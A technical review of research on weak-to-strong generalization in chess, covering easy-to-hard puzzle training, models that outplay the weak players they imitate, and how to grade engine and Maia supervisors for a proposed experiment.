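A person who has learned to solve small mazes can solve a large one by spending more time on it. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues tested whether neural networks can do something similar, using chess puzzles as one of three tasks.

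An ordinary feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers. A recurrent network of the kind they used applies one block of layers repeatedly, feeding the block's output back in. After training, the network can repeat the block more times without any change to its weights. If the block has learned one step of a general method, running it more times might solve harder problems.

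The researchers trained the chess networks from scratch on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1385, using correct answers. During training, the recurrent networks ran their four-layer block 20 to 24 times. The researchers then tested the networks on 100,000 puzzles rated above 1385, varying the number of repetitions for the recurrent ones. The networks scored each square, and an answer counted as correct only if the two highest-scoring squares were the ones the piece moves from and to. For each puzzle, the recurrent network's answer came from the repetition at which it was most confident.

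Recurrent networks scored 92% on new puzzles from the easy range, and feed-forward networks scored 84%. The gap was wider on the harder puzzles, and extra repetitions raised the recurrent networks' score further. But the researchers describe these chess gains as modest compared with those on the other tasks. On mazes, networks trained on a 9×9 grid solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five extra repetitions raised that share to over 70%.

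Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) made two improvements in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They gave the block the original problem at every repetition, so the network always had access to it. They also trained the network to improve partial solutions from random starting points, which discourages it from learning steps that work only at a particular repetition. The table gives the accuracy of their networks in per cent. They trained all the recurrent ones with at most 30 repetitions.

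| Network | New puzzles from the easy range | Next 100,000 puzzles by difficulty | Repetition with the best score on the harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 83.2 | 61.2 | – |
| Recurrent, original design | 92.9 | 78.8 | 32 |
| Recurrent, both improvements | 94.2 | 82.7 | 57 |

The recurrent design clearly helps, since the feed-forward network loses 22 points on the harder puzzles and the best recurrent one loses 11.5. Longer thinking probably doesn't explain much of this. The original design did best at repetition 32, only two more than it used in training. By contrast, the best networks trained only on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, running for nearly 1,000 repetitions. The advantage on chess may come mostly from reusing the same layers during training, which seems to produce more general rules.

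These chess figures also leave out about half of the models, because Bansal and colleagues excluded any network that didn't reach 99% accuracy on its training puzzles.

The harder puzzles in the table are just above the training range. On much harder ones, Bansal and colleagues found an apparent limit that their improvements raised but didn't remove. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, later built a more stable recurrent network whose repetitions are guaranteed to settle on one answer. It seemed to reach the same limit, so instability probably isn't the main cause.

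A more likely cause is that harder chess puzzles, unlike larger mazes, don't always need just more steps of the same method. Every chess puzzle has the same 64 squares. Some highly rated puzzles require looking further ahead, and extra repetitions might help with those. Others may be hard because people overlook a particular kind of move, and a network that never saw that kind of move in training may not find it however long it runs. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves questioned whether a higher rating means a puzzle needs more computation.

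This agrees well with OpenAI's result, even though the models had little in common. OpenAI pretrained its student models on human games and then trained them on 50,000 easy puzzles, while the recurrent networks were trained from scratch on 600,000. In both experiments, training on easy puzzles helped with somewhat harder ones but much less with the hardest.

### Choosing puzzles by which models can solve them

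Both experiments define "easy" by human ratings. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) instead used the results of a series of models. For chess, they used Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. They ran it at ratings from 1000 to 1900, in steps of 100, and checked which settings found the correct move in each puzzle.

The researchers kept only "transitional" puzzles, which every setting below some level fails and every setting from that level up solves. For example, a puzzle that the 1000 to 1400 settings fail and the 1500 to 1900 settings solve is transitional at level 1500. They excluded any puzzle that the 1200 setting solves and the 1300 setting fails, because the weaker setting may have solved it by luck. They kept 20,000 puzzles for each of the nine levels, from about 5.8 million.

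They then trained the weakest setting on these puzzles in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy, and random order. The training target was always the correct move, so the stronger settings selected the puzzles but didn't label them. The baselines were ordinary random puzzles and puzzles ordered by human rating, number of legal moves, solution length, or how many settings solved them.

Easy-to-hard order did best, followed by random and then hard-to-easy order, and all three beat the baselines. In a separate comparison, easy-to-hard order scored 6.0% higher than random sampling on puzzles and 9.9% higher on ordinary game positions. These gains are relative, and the absolute difference on puzzles was about 3 to 4 percentage points. Ordering by human rating did about as well as random sampling, and ordering by the number of legal moves did 7.3% worse. Each of these comparisons used a test set matched to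 its own measure of difficulty, so the percentages can't be compared directly across measures.

The benefit also carried over from game positions to puzzles. A model trained on transitional positions in easy-to-hard order solved 35.5% of the test puzzles, more than models trained in the other orders or the baselines that used outside measures of difficulty.

The easy-to-hard course ends with the hardest transitional puzzles and their correct answers, and even its first puzzles are ones the weakest setting fails. A supervisor who could label only easy puzzles would have to stop partway through the course, so this result doesn't show that easy puzzles are enough.

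Another experiment in the paper comes closer to training only on easy puzzles. The researchers trained settings of different strengths on puzzles from one level at a time, then tested them on puzzles from the level just above their own. The 1400 setting, for example, improved most at level 1500 when it trained on level 1500 puzzles. Easier training puzzles usually helped less, even though all their labels were correct. But the best training puzzles came from the same level as the test puzzles, so they may have helped more because they were similar to the test puzzles, not because they were harder. Testing every trained model at every level would help separate these explanations.

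The weakest setting could also improve for a simpler reason. The 1000 and 1900 settings are the same network with a different rating as input, so training the 1000 setting on puzzles that only stronger settings solve may partly teach the network to ignore the low rating and play as well as it already can. That would be elicitation, but of a skill that raising the rating would also bring out, and OpenAI's models had no such input.

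The gains may also depend on short training. The chess runs lasted only 90 to 180 weight updates, and Inamdar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of examples made no difference when training was long and the data were clean.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

The *Level Up* results also show that human ratings only loosely track what is hard for a model. At every setting, the puzzles Maia-2 solved had an average human rating between 1352 and 1360. Transitional puzzles at higher levels were harder for people, but their average rating rose only from 1525 to 1646, while the rating given to Maia-2 rose by 800 points. Even the highest-level puzzles were therefore far easier on average than OpenAI's hard set. Maia-2 imitates people, so human ratings might track difficulty even less closely for a model that doesn't.

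The mismatch can be larger in general language models. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on one-move Lichess puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo did best on the simpler puzzles, but Claude 3 Opus did best on the harder ones, and its accuracy rose with difficulty. The prompts included Stockfish evaluations, so the rise may partly reflect how the model used that help. An easy first move followed by a hard second one can't explain the rise, because each solution was only one move long. That explanation remains possible in OpenAI's experiment, which scored only the first move.

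Ding and colleagues also finetuned small GPT-2 models, pretrained on chess games, on one band of difficulty at a time. Compared with a model trained on mixed puzzles, each did best near its own band, though the benefit extended further beyond that band in chess than in their two mathematics datasets. Puzzles with similar human ratings therefore evidently have something in common that a model can learn.

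A problem's difficulty for people determines whether they can label it, but how far a model has to generalize from their labels depends on how difficult the problem is for the model. If a model trained on puzzles rated below 1200 solves one rated 2000, it has gone beyond what many people could have labelled, but the puzzle may have been easy for it even before training. The model's zero-shot score helps to check this, though a low score can also mean that the model didn't understand the format.

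The failure on OpenAI's hard set is similarly ambiguous. Training on correct answers to easy puzzles did not improve play on puzzles that people find hard, either because the models lacked the skill or because the training failed to bring it out.

A better test would sort puzzles both by human rating and by the smallest model that solves them after training on correct answers to puzzles of all difficulties. The most informative puzzles would be those rated above 2000 that small models fail and the strong ceiling model solves. The easy training set would also need to be sorted in both ways, because some puzzles with a human rating of 1200 or lower may be hard for the student.

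## Models that outplay the weak human players they learned from

People can also be the weak supervisors. If a network learns chess only from the games of weak players, their moves, including their blunders, are its weak labels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether such a network can become stronger than the players. They define "transcendence" as a model outperforming the best of the people it learned from.

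### The experiment with capped ratings

The researchers started from about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and made three training sets, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on each set. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, without board positions, the rules, player ratings or engine evaluations.

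The researchers measured the models' strength in games against Stockfish. To rate Stockfish, they first had it play several hundred games on Lichess against bots based on Maia, the network that imitates human players. This put Stockfish's levels 1, 3 and 5 at about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each model then played 100 games against each level, and lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five tries.

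The results depended heavily on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model picks from its predicted moves. At temperature 1, the model plays a move 20% of the time if it gives that move a probability of 20%. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. The model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap. At temperature 1, none of the models did. The gain for the 1000 model is large. By the Elo formula, a 1000-rated player should score about 4% against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels, and a 1450-rated player about 36%.

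Maia's developers had already seen each version of their engine play above the level of the players it learned from (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*). They compare the weakest version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and Malach (2024), in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the later experiment, put its rating at about 1500 and call that version their main inspiration.

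### Why the likeliest move acts as a vote

Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the training data, and player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. With unlimited data, a model trained to predict their moves learns the average:

$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Let $R(f)$ be the average quality of the moves that $f$ plays, for instance the share that are best moves. At temperature 1, the model plays like a randomly chosen player on every move, so

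$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that copies the average player can't beat the best one, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it (the paper's Proposition 1).

Sampling at temperature $\tau$ usually means raising each averaged probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the most likely move gets all the probability. According to Proposition 2, sampling at every low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if always playing the most likely move does. The proposition doesn't establish whether the most likely move is good, which depends on the players' errors.

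Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time. When they miss it, player A takes a pawn, player B retreats a knight and player C gives a pointless check. A model that averages their moves gives the best move a probability of 40% and each error 20%, so its most likely move is the best one. But if all three players take the pawn whenever they miss the best move, the model gives the pawn capture 60%, making it the most likely move.

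| How often the model finds the best move | Three different errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Likeliest move only | 100% | 0% |

Playing the most likely move therefore works like a vote in which the most popular move wins, even without a majority. The vote only helps if the model learns from at least two of these players and they make different errors. A model trained on player A alone would learn to give the pawn capture a probability of 60%, and at a low temperature it would always take the pawn.

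A model can outplay a single player it learned from if that player's errors are random (Proposition 3). Suppose a player picks a random legal move 90% of the time and the best move otherwise. With 30 legal moves, the player makes the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3%. A model trained on enough of these games would play the best move every time at a low temperature. Here the vote is among the same player's many attempts.

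Shared errors can make a vote less accurate than its average member, but *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, shows that the vote's error rate is never more than twice the average member's. The vote can be wrong only in positions where at least half of the players' choices are wrong. If the players are wrong 20% of the time overall, that can happen in at most 40% of positions.

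Practice differs from this theory in two ways. After about move 15, most positions in the data occur only once, so the data has only one player's move for each. The model has to pool what players did in similar positions, and how well it does this depends on what it treats as similar. The models also write moves one character at a time, whereas the propositions are about whole moves. If the best move is a queen move with a probability of 40%, and the three errors are different knight moves with 20% each, the letter N has a probability of 60%. At a low temperature, the model would then start writing a knight move and get the position wrong.

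### Gains in a few positions

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. They had the 1000 model play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 moves it could have played in the same position at a higher temperature, and used Stockfish to compare them.

| Temperature | Average winning chances | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
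|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 improves winning chances by only about 2 percentage points per move on average. The gain is small in most positions and exceeds 5 points in some, as expected if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. In one of the paper's examples, a queen can take a rook or a bishop but would be lost on the next move. As the temperature falls, the model increasingly chooses to take a pawn with check instead.

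Even at the lowest temperature, the model picks Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time. Many of its other moves are probably fine, since ordinary positions often have several good moves. But many errors clearly remain after the vote.

### Scattered and shared errors in human play

Maia gives a rough idea of how often weak players make the same errors. Anderson and colleagues report that even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. A model that plays by vote would repeat the blunders Maia predicts, because they are the moves Maia rates most likely. In the other positions, it would avoid the player's blunder but could still play another bad move.

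Errors are probably more scattered at low ratings. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer version of Maia in *Chessformer* and found that its accuracy in predicting weak players' moves levels off at around 50%. They describe weak play as unsophisticated but inconsistent, and strong play as more consistent but harder to model. Fast games may add to the inconsistency, because players short of time make some moves almost at random.

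Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the 1500 model didn't pass its cap. They think a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a noisy 2000-rated one. To check this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in about 3,000 common positions from each training set. The moves varied less as the cap rose, as they expected. In a simulation where they controlled how much the supervisors' errors varied, the trained model beat the best supervisor only when the errors varied a lot and the temperature was low.

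The chess measurement is weaker evidence than the simulation because it counts variety among good moves as well as bad ones, and mostly leaves out the middlegame, where few positions repeat. All three models ended up at around 1500, and a simpler explanation is that a network of this size, with this much training, may not be able to play much better when it has to work out the position from a list of moves. Training the same network on games by 2000-rated players would help to settle this. If it still reached only 1500, the lack of variety would not be needed to explain the result.

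Size is probably not the only cause, though, because a larger model also had trouble matching strong players. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie, a 355-million-parameter model, on games by players of all levels. Unlike the capped models, Allie received the players' ratings as input, so the researchers could choose which level it imitated. They then had it play people on Lichess.

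When Allie sampled its moves and imitated its opponents' level, it performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100. This fits Proposition 1, since copying the average player gave roughly average strength. Against players rated around 2500, it performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it played the likeliest one, which is in effect a vote. The vote added about 120 points but left Allie 240 points short of the players it was imitating. When Allie also searched through possible continuations, it reached 2528. Strong players find many of their moves by calculating ahead, and a network that imitates those moves without calculating probably makes errors that the players don't. A vote can't fix those errors if they are built into the network's predictions.

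### Other ways to outperform the supervisors

Some of the same researchers later studied what can happen when errors don't cancel. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate the voting effect from two others, which they call skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three on facts about invented people and places, so that the models couldn't already know the answers.

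To test the voting effect, the researchers simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on what the experts wrote got over 80% of the facts right at a low temperature, but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. This confirms that training can produce the voting effect, but it is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs in practice, because the researchers made the errors random.

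Skill selection works even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better speak up more often. Proposition 1 assumes that every player contributes equally to every position, and dropping that assumption removes the limit. Suppose player A plays the best move in 90% of endgames and 30% of openings, while player B does the reverse. On a test that is half endgames and half openings, both score 60%, and so does a model that copies them equally. But if A supplies 80% of the endgame examples and B supplies 80% of the opening examples, the model's score is

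$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$$

The model beats both players, even at temperature 1. In the experiments, accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Something similar could happen with chess openings, because players reach the positions of their favourite opening more often than other players do and probably know them better.

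Skill generalization means correctly answering a question when none of the experts knew the answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no rule for choosing among several models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong, so neither voting nor selection can produce skill generalization. Abreu and colleagues tested for it with questions that required combining two facts known to different experts. Their model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which facts appear together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

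This work makes the original result look less general, since voting is only one way a model can outperform its supervisors, though it is the only one the chess experiment set out to test. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and don't claim that their models found ideas a human expert couldn't.

### Comparison with a pretrained student

An important difference in the labels may explain why the 1000 model succeeded while OpenAI got poor results with very weak supervisors. The capped models learned from many thousands of people with different weaknesses. Burns and colleagues used one supervisor for each student and recorded only its most likely move, which removed any random variation in the supervisor's choices but kept its consistent mistakes. They also scored each student on its most likely move, so lowering the temperature could not have improved the results.

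Consistent mistakes are also easier for a student to learn. Lang et al. (2024) derive a bound that reflects this in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their account, a student outperforms its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

Using several small models as supervisors may not solve the problem, because they may well share their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Chess positions have many more wrong answers, so agreement might be lower, but small models trained on the same games could still miss the same kinds of moves.

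The capped models learned chess only from weak players, so they had to improve on their teachers by combining those players' moves. OpenAI's pretrained students could also draw on the games by stronger players in their pretraining data.

A network can encode much more about a position than its moves reflect. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, with almost no difference between low and high settings. They then retrained only the network's output layer to choose the best moves. On new positions, the network's accuracy at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

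This is good evidence that a model can play weakly despite having strong knowledge, but it isn't weak-to-strong generalization. The retraining used correct moves, and Maia-2 had originally learned from strong players as well as weak ones. It could also already solve the selected positions at its highest setting. Retraining the 1000 model in the same way would be more informative, because it learned only from weak players.

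Newer language models would start from a much higher level than either the capped models or their supervisors. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. If one of these models were trained on the games of 1000-rated players and then played at 1500, it would be 500 points stronger than its supervisors but more than 500 points weaker than it was before the training.

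## Grading the supervisor: shallow engines, handicapped engines and Maia

A puzzle database doesn't record which move an 1100-rated player would choose, so researchers who want labels from a supervisor of a given strength need a program to generate them. They can stop a strong engine's search early, make the engine pick worse moves at random, or train a network to imitate people with a particular rating. Supervisors made in these ways could solve the same number of puzzles but make very different mistakes, which probably affects what a student learns from them.

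Language models are harder to grade this way. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used two supervisors of different strengths, but the supervisors and their students also came from different model families, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of supervisor strength.

### Limiting the search depth

Chess engines skip most lines, so their depth limit doesn't determine exactly which mates they can find. A search that examined every line to depth 9 would always find a checkmate in five moves, which takes nine half-moves, counting both sides. But according to the FAQ on Stockfish's website, the engine drops unpromising branches, searches others less deeply, and follows important moves such as checks beyond the nominal depth. At high depths, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. It sometimes missed short mates that a complete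 search would have found at a lower depth. "Depth 5" can therefore mean different things in different versions, so researchers need to measure how many puzzles each version solves.

A shallow engine's errors are consistent. If it runs on one processor thread and starts with an empty memory, it should choose the same move every time in the same position. It should also make similar errors in similar positions. Suppose a puzzle starts with a rook sacrifice that wins a queen four half-moves later. A search that stops after three half-moves includes the loss of the rook but not the gain of the queen, so the engine rejects the sacrifice. It would reject the sacrifice in other puzzles of this type too, and its labels would teach a student not to give up rooks.

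Weak players make different mistakes from these. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how often Stockfish, limited to each depth from 1 to 15, chose the move a person had played on Lichess. It used nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating range from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. The sets left out the first ten half-moves of each game and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

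Every reported version of Stockfish matched the 1900-rated players best. On that test set, the share of human moves it matched fell from 39.1% at depth 1 to 35.4% at depth 5, then rose to 39.8% at depth 9 and 41.1% at depth 15. Depth 15 matched 1100-rated players about 5 percentage points less often than 1900-rated ones. Even so, the strongest version of Stockfish was generally the best at predicting a weak player's moves. Limiting an engine's depth can make it lose as often as a weak player without making it choose similar moves.

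### Stockfish's skill setting

Stockfish also has a skill setting that runs from 0 to 20, with 20 as full strength. At lower levels, the engine finds at least four candidate moves and chooses among them partly at random. If $L$ is the level, $s_1$ the score of the best candidate and $s_i$ the score of candidate $i$, it picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$s_i + \frac{w\,(s_1 - s_i) + \delta\, r_i}{128}, \qquad w = 120 - 2L$$

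Here $r_i$ is a random whole number from 0 to $w-1$, and $\delta$ is the gap between the best and worst candidates, capped at one pawn. The first term in the numerator makes up for most of a bad move's disadvantage, and the second adds a random bonus.

If the engine had to choose only between the best move and one that is three pawns worse, it would choose the worse move about 32% of the time at level 0, 13% at level 5, 1% at level 10, and never at level 15.

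A low skill level in Stockfish combines a shallow engine's consistent errors with random ones. At level $L$, the code makes the random choice as soon as the search reaches depth $1 + L$, so level 0 chooses its move after a search to depth 1, and level 5 after a search to depth 6. Any deeper search that follows doesn't change the choice. *rshogi-core 0.1.4*, an engine for Japanese chess, copies this rule. The rule contradicts the statement in *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) that skill levels do not limit search depth, so even level 0 can look far ahead.

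The random part is large enough to make games differ. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, ran 100,000 games between copies of Stockfish and found that the positions after White's tenth move were as varied as 99,895 equally likely positions, so hardly any two games had reached the same one. This doesn't require much randomness in each choice, since two equally likely options at each of the 19 half-moves would already allow more than 500,000 sequences.

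### Elo ratings for the skill levels

Frisoni and colleagues list Stockfish's own approximate ratings for the levels, which come from tournaments between versions of the engine. Level 0 is rated at about 1320, level 1 at 1468, level 5 at 2204 and level 20 at 3200 or more. They warn that these values depend on the hardware, version, time limit and available memory.

Time and hardware affect a low level's rating even though the level barely uses them. Any modern computer reaches depth 1 almost instantly, so a faster processor should hardly change how level 0 plays. But it does help opponents that search until their time runs out, so level 0 would lose more games and get a lower rating.

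Such tables can be inaccurate, as the history of the setting shows. Users can also request an Elo rating, which Stockfish converts to a skill level. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) describes how the developers fitted the first conversion using a tournament in which each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. They tied the scale to one older engine rated about 2000 and called this link "a bit weak". Two engines finished 200 Elo points apart in the tournament but were 300 apart on CCRL's rating list.

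Under the old conversion, level 5 corresponded to about 1870. The new calibration released with Stockfish 16 in 2023 puts the same level more than 300 points higher. Some of that difference is probably real, because the engine's evaluation had improved. A user's test from before the change suggests that the old ratings were too low. In *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, a forum thread by Chesskobra and Peeler, Peeler reports that Stockfish 15.1 had to be set to about 2150 to play at around 2700 on CCRL's scale. The old conversion turns 2150 into skill level 8.5, which the new one places at about 2670.

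None of these numbers is a human rating. Levels 1 and 5 are 736 points apart in Stockfish's table but 590 apart in the Lichess calibration by Zhang and colleagues. This fits Kaufman's remark in *elo ratings in stockfish* that engine ratings are known to overstate differences in human terms, though different testing conditions may also explain part of the gap. The word "level" is also ambiguous, because Lichess numbers its computer opponents from 1 to 8 and combines a skill setting with a depth limit for each.

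Researchers can avoid part of the problem by limiting how many positions Stockfish examines instead of how long it searches. Frisoni and colleagues allowed 100,000 positions per move, so that a slower or busier computer would not weaken the engine.

### Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia because neither shallow engines nor partly trained versions of Leela Chess Zero were specific to players of a particular strength. They used Leela's network design but trained it to predict people's moves instead of the best ones. They trained nine networks, one for each rating range from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games. Maia does no search because, although search would make it stronger, even a small search lowered its accuracy at predicting people's moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

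Each Maia network was most accurate on players near its own rating, usually those one range higher. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8%, on 1200-rated players, and the 1900 network at 52.9%, on 1900-rated players. The worst result was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted 1100-rated players' moves, which still matched the best result for any version of Stockfish or Leela on any group.

Two newer versions are more accurate. The table gives the percentage of human moves each system predicted. The columns use different positions and ways of averaging, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

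| System | 2020 test, best rating range | Maia-2 test, average of three skill groups | Lichess blitz games from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1 | 40.4 | – |
| Original Maia | 52.9 (1900 network) | 51.4 (1500 network) | 51.6 (network closest to the player's rating) |
| Maia-2 | – | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| Allie, with search | – | – | 55.9 |
| Maia-3 | – | – | 57.1 |

For grading supervisors, Maia-2's main improvement is that its predictions are more consistent across ratings. The original networks were trained separately, so they might predict a good move at 1300, a blunder at 1400 and the good move again at 1500. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of positions with Maia-2, compared with 1% with the original networks.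 Most positions still don't follow the expected pattern, but raising Maia-2's rating is less likely to change its moves for no good reason.

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on games chosen to represent all skill levels equally. It accepts any numerical rating, which allows finer steps than Maia-2's 100-point groups. Maia-2 uses only the current position, but Maia-3 also uses the seven before it, which puzzles can supply if they come with the full list of moves. Maia-3's higher accuracy at predicting human moves should make its mistakes more like people's, but it doesn't mean Maia-3 plays better chess at a given rating setting.

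A Maia network generally plays above the rating it imitates. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) puts Maia-1100 at about 1600 on Lichess. The main reason is probably the voting effect. Another may be that the training data leave out moves made in severe time trouble, when people blunder more. Sampling Maia's moves should bring it closer to the level of the players it learned from.

### What "Elo-matched" should mean

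Two supervisors could be called "Elo-matched" because of the ratings of the players they imitate, their results in games or their accuracy on puzzles. Maia-1100 would be the clear favourite in a game against a version of Stockfish that plays at 1100, so the two match only if Maia is given the rating of the players it imitates.

Engines that perform equally well in games can differ in puzzle accuracy. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, a convolutional Leela network had about the same playing rating as a 9-million-parameter model from Ruoss and colleagues but solved fewer puzzles, 82.1% against 86.2%. For an experiment that trains and tests students on puzzles, puzzle accuracy is the measure to use when matching supervisors.

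Accuracy on ordinary positions would be a poor way to grade the supervisor. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 5 in 47% of positions, as Maia-1900 in 46%, and as the strongest version of Leela in 47%. If depth 15 supplied the answers, a shallow engine, an imitation of good amateurs and a very strong network would all seem about equally accurate. Many of their disagreements with depth 15 must have been between moves of similar quality.

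Judging by the same data, supervisors with similar scores can often choose different moves. Maia-1900 and Stockfish at depth 5 chose the same move in 40% of positions. Maia-1100 and Maia-1900 did so in 65%, although the players they imitate are 800 rating points apart. Changing Maia's rating may therefore produce a fairly narrow range of supervisors.

### What the errors might do to a student

The predictions below are inferences from how the supervisors work and from results on other tasks. They assume that the supervisors all solve the same number of puzzles.

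**Shallow engines** should give the lowest PGR if students can learn their errors, but even consistent errors can be hard to imitate. A student that chooses moves without searching might copy an engine that looks one half-move ahead but struggle to reproduce the result of a search to depth 6. It might instead learn a simpler and possibly better rule. If so, PGR would rise with the engine's depth, both because more labels would be correct and because the remaining errors would be harder to copy.

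Random handicaps should give the highest PGR. OpenAI's control on science questions supports this, since random errors did much less harm there than errors the student could imitate. However, the errors from Stockfish's skill setting aren't purely random. At level 0, the most likely label is the best move found by a depth-1 search, so a student that averaged out all the randomness would end up close to a depth-1 engine. It could do better only by using its own knowledge. Researchers can produce purely random errors by starting with the correct move and replacing it at random in a chosen share of puzzles.

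**Maia** should fall in between if researchers sample its moves, since people's errors are partly shared and partly scattered. If Maia always gives its likeliest move, most of the scattered errors disappear and the labels contain mainly the shared ones. The choice between the two methods can make PGR misleading. Suppose Maia solves 28% of puzzles when sampled and 35% when it gives its likeliest move, and a student with a ceiling of 60% reaches 36% on either set of labels. PGR is 0.25 with the sampled labels and 0.04 with the likeliest-move labels, although the students are equally good.

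Maia's labels might also be less useful to a student that has read many human games, because the student may already favour the same natural-looking mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that, across 12 pairs of language models and 15 language tasks, students gained more when their answers before training were less similar to their supervisor's. If the same holds in chess, a shallow engine could supervise such a student better than Maia, even though the engine's errors are more consistent. This conflicts with the prediction that shallow engines would do worst, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

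### An experiment with graded supervisors

A search found no experiments that trained students on labels from Maia or engines of graded strength. The closest is the *Level Up* curriculum, in which Inamdar and colleagues used Maia-2's settings to select puzzles but trained on the correct moves. They chose Maia-2 over depth-limited engines partly because they considered the engines' loss of strength poorly calibrated. Burns and colleagues varied their supervisors' strength only by changing the size of the language model, so the type of errors may have changed along with their number.

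A suitable experiment could work as follows.

1. **Prepare the puzzles.** Researchers set aside 50,000 Lichess puzzles for training the students and 5,000 for testing. They check every answer with a recent version of Stockfish, using a fixed number of positions per puzzle, and remove puzzles with more than one winning move.
2. **Match the supervisors.** They measure how many puzzles Stockfish solves at several shallow depths. At each depth, they look for a Maia-3 rating and a rate of random errors that give the same accuracy, both overall and within bands of puzzle difficulty. Four strengths, such as 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, would be enough to show a trend.
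3. **Label the same puzzles.** Each supervisor gives one move for each of the 50,000 training puzzles.
4. **Train one type of student.** Every run starts from the same pretrained model and uses the same number of updates. A ceiling model trains on the correct answers to these puzzles.
5. **Compare the results.** The researchers plot PGR against the supervisor's accuracy, with a separate line for each type of error. They also report the student's score before training and how often it repeats its supervisor's wrong moves, before and after training.

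At each strength, the supervisors have the same score and the student has the same ceiling, so any difference in PGR comes from the students' scores. With a supervisor at 30% and a ceiling of 60%, a 2-point difference between two students' scores is a difference of about 0.07 in PGR. Chance variation between training runs could easily be that large, so each setting would need several runs.

Maia-3 might not cover the whole range of accuracies. Weakening it with random errors would defeat the purpose, because its mistakes would become more like the random supervisor's. It would be better to leave out accuracies at which the supervisors can't be matched.

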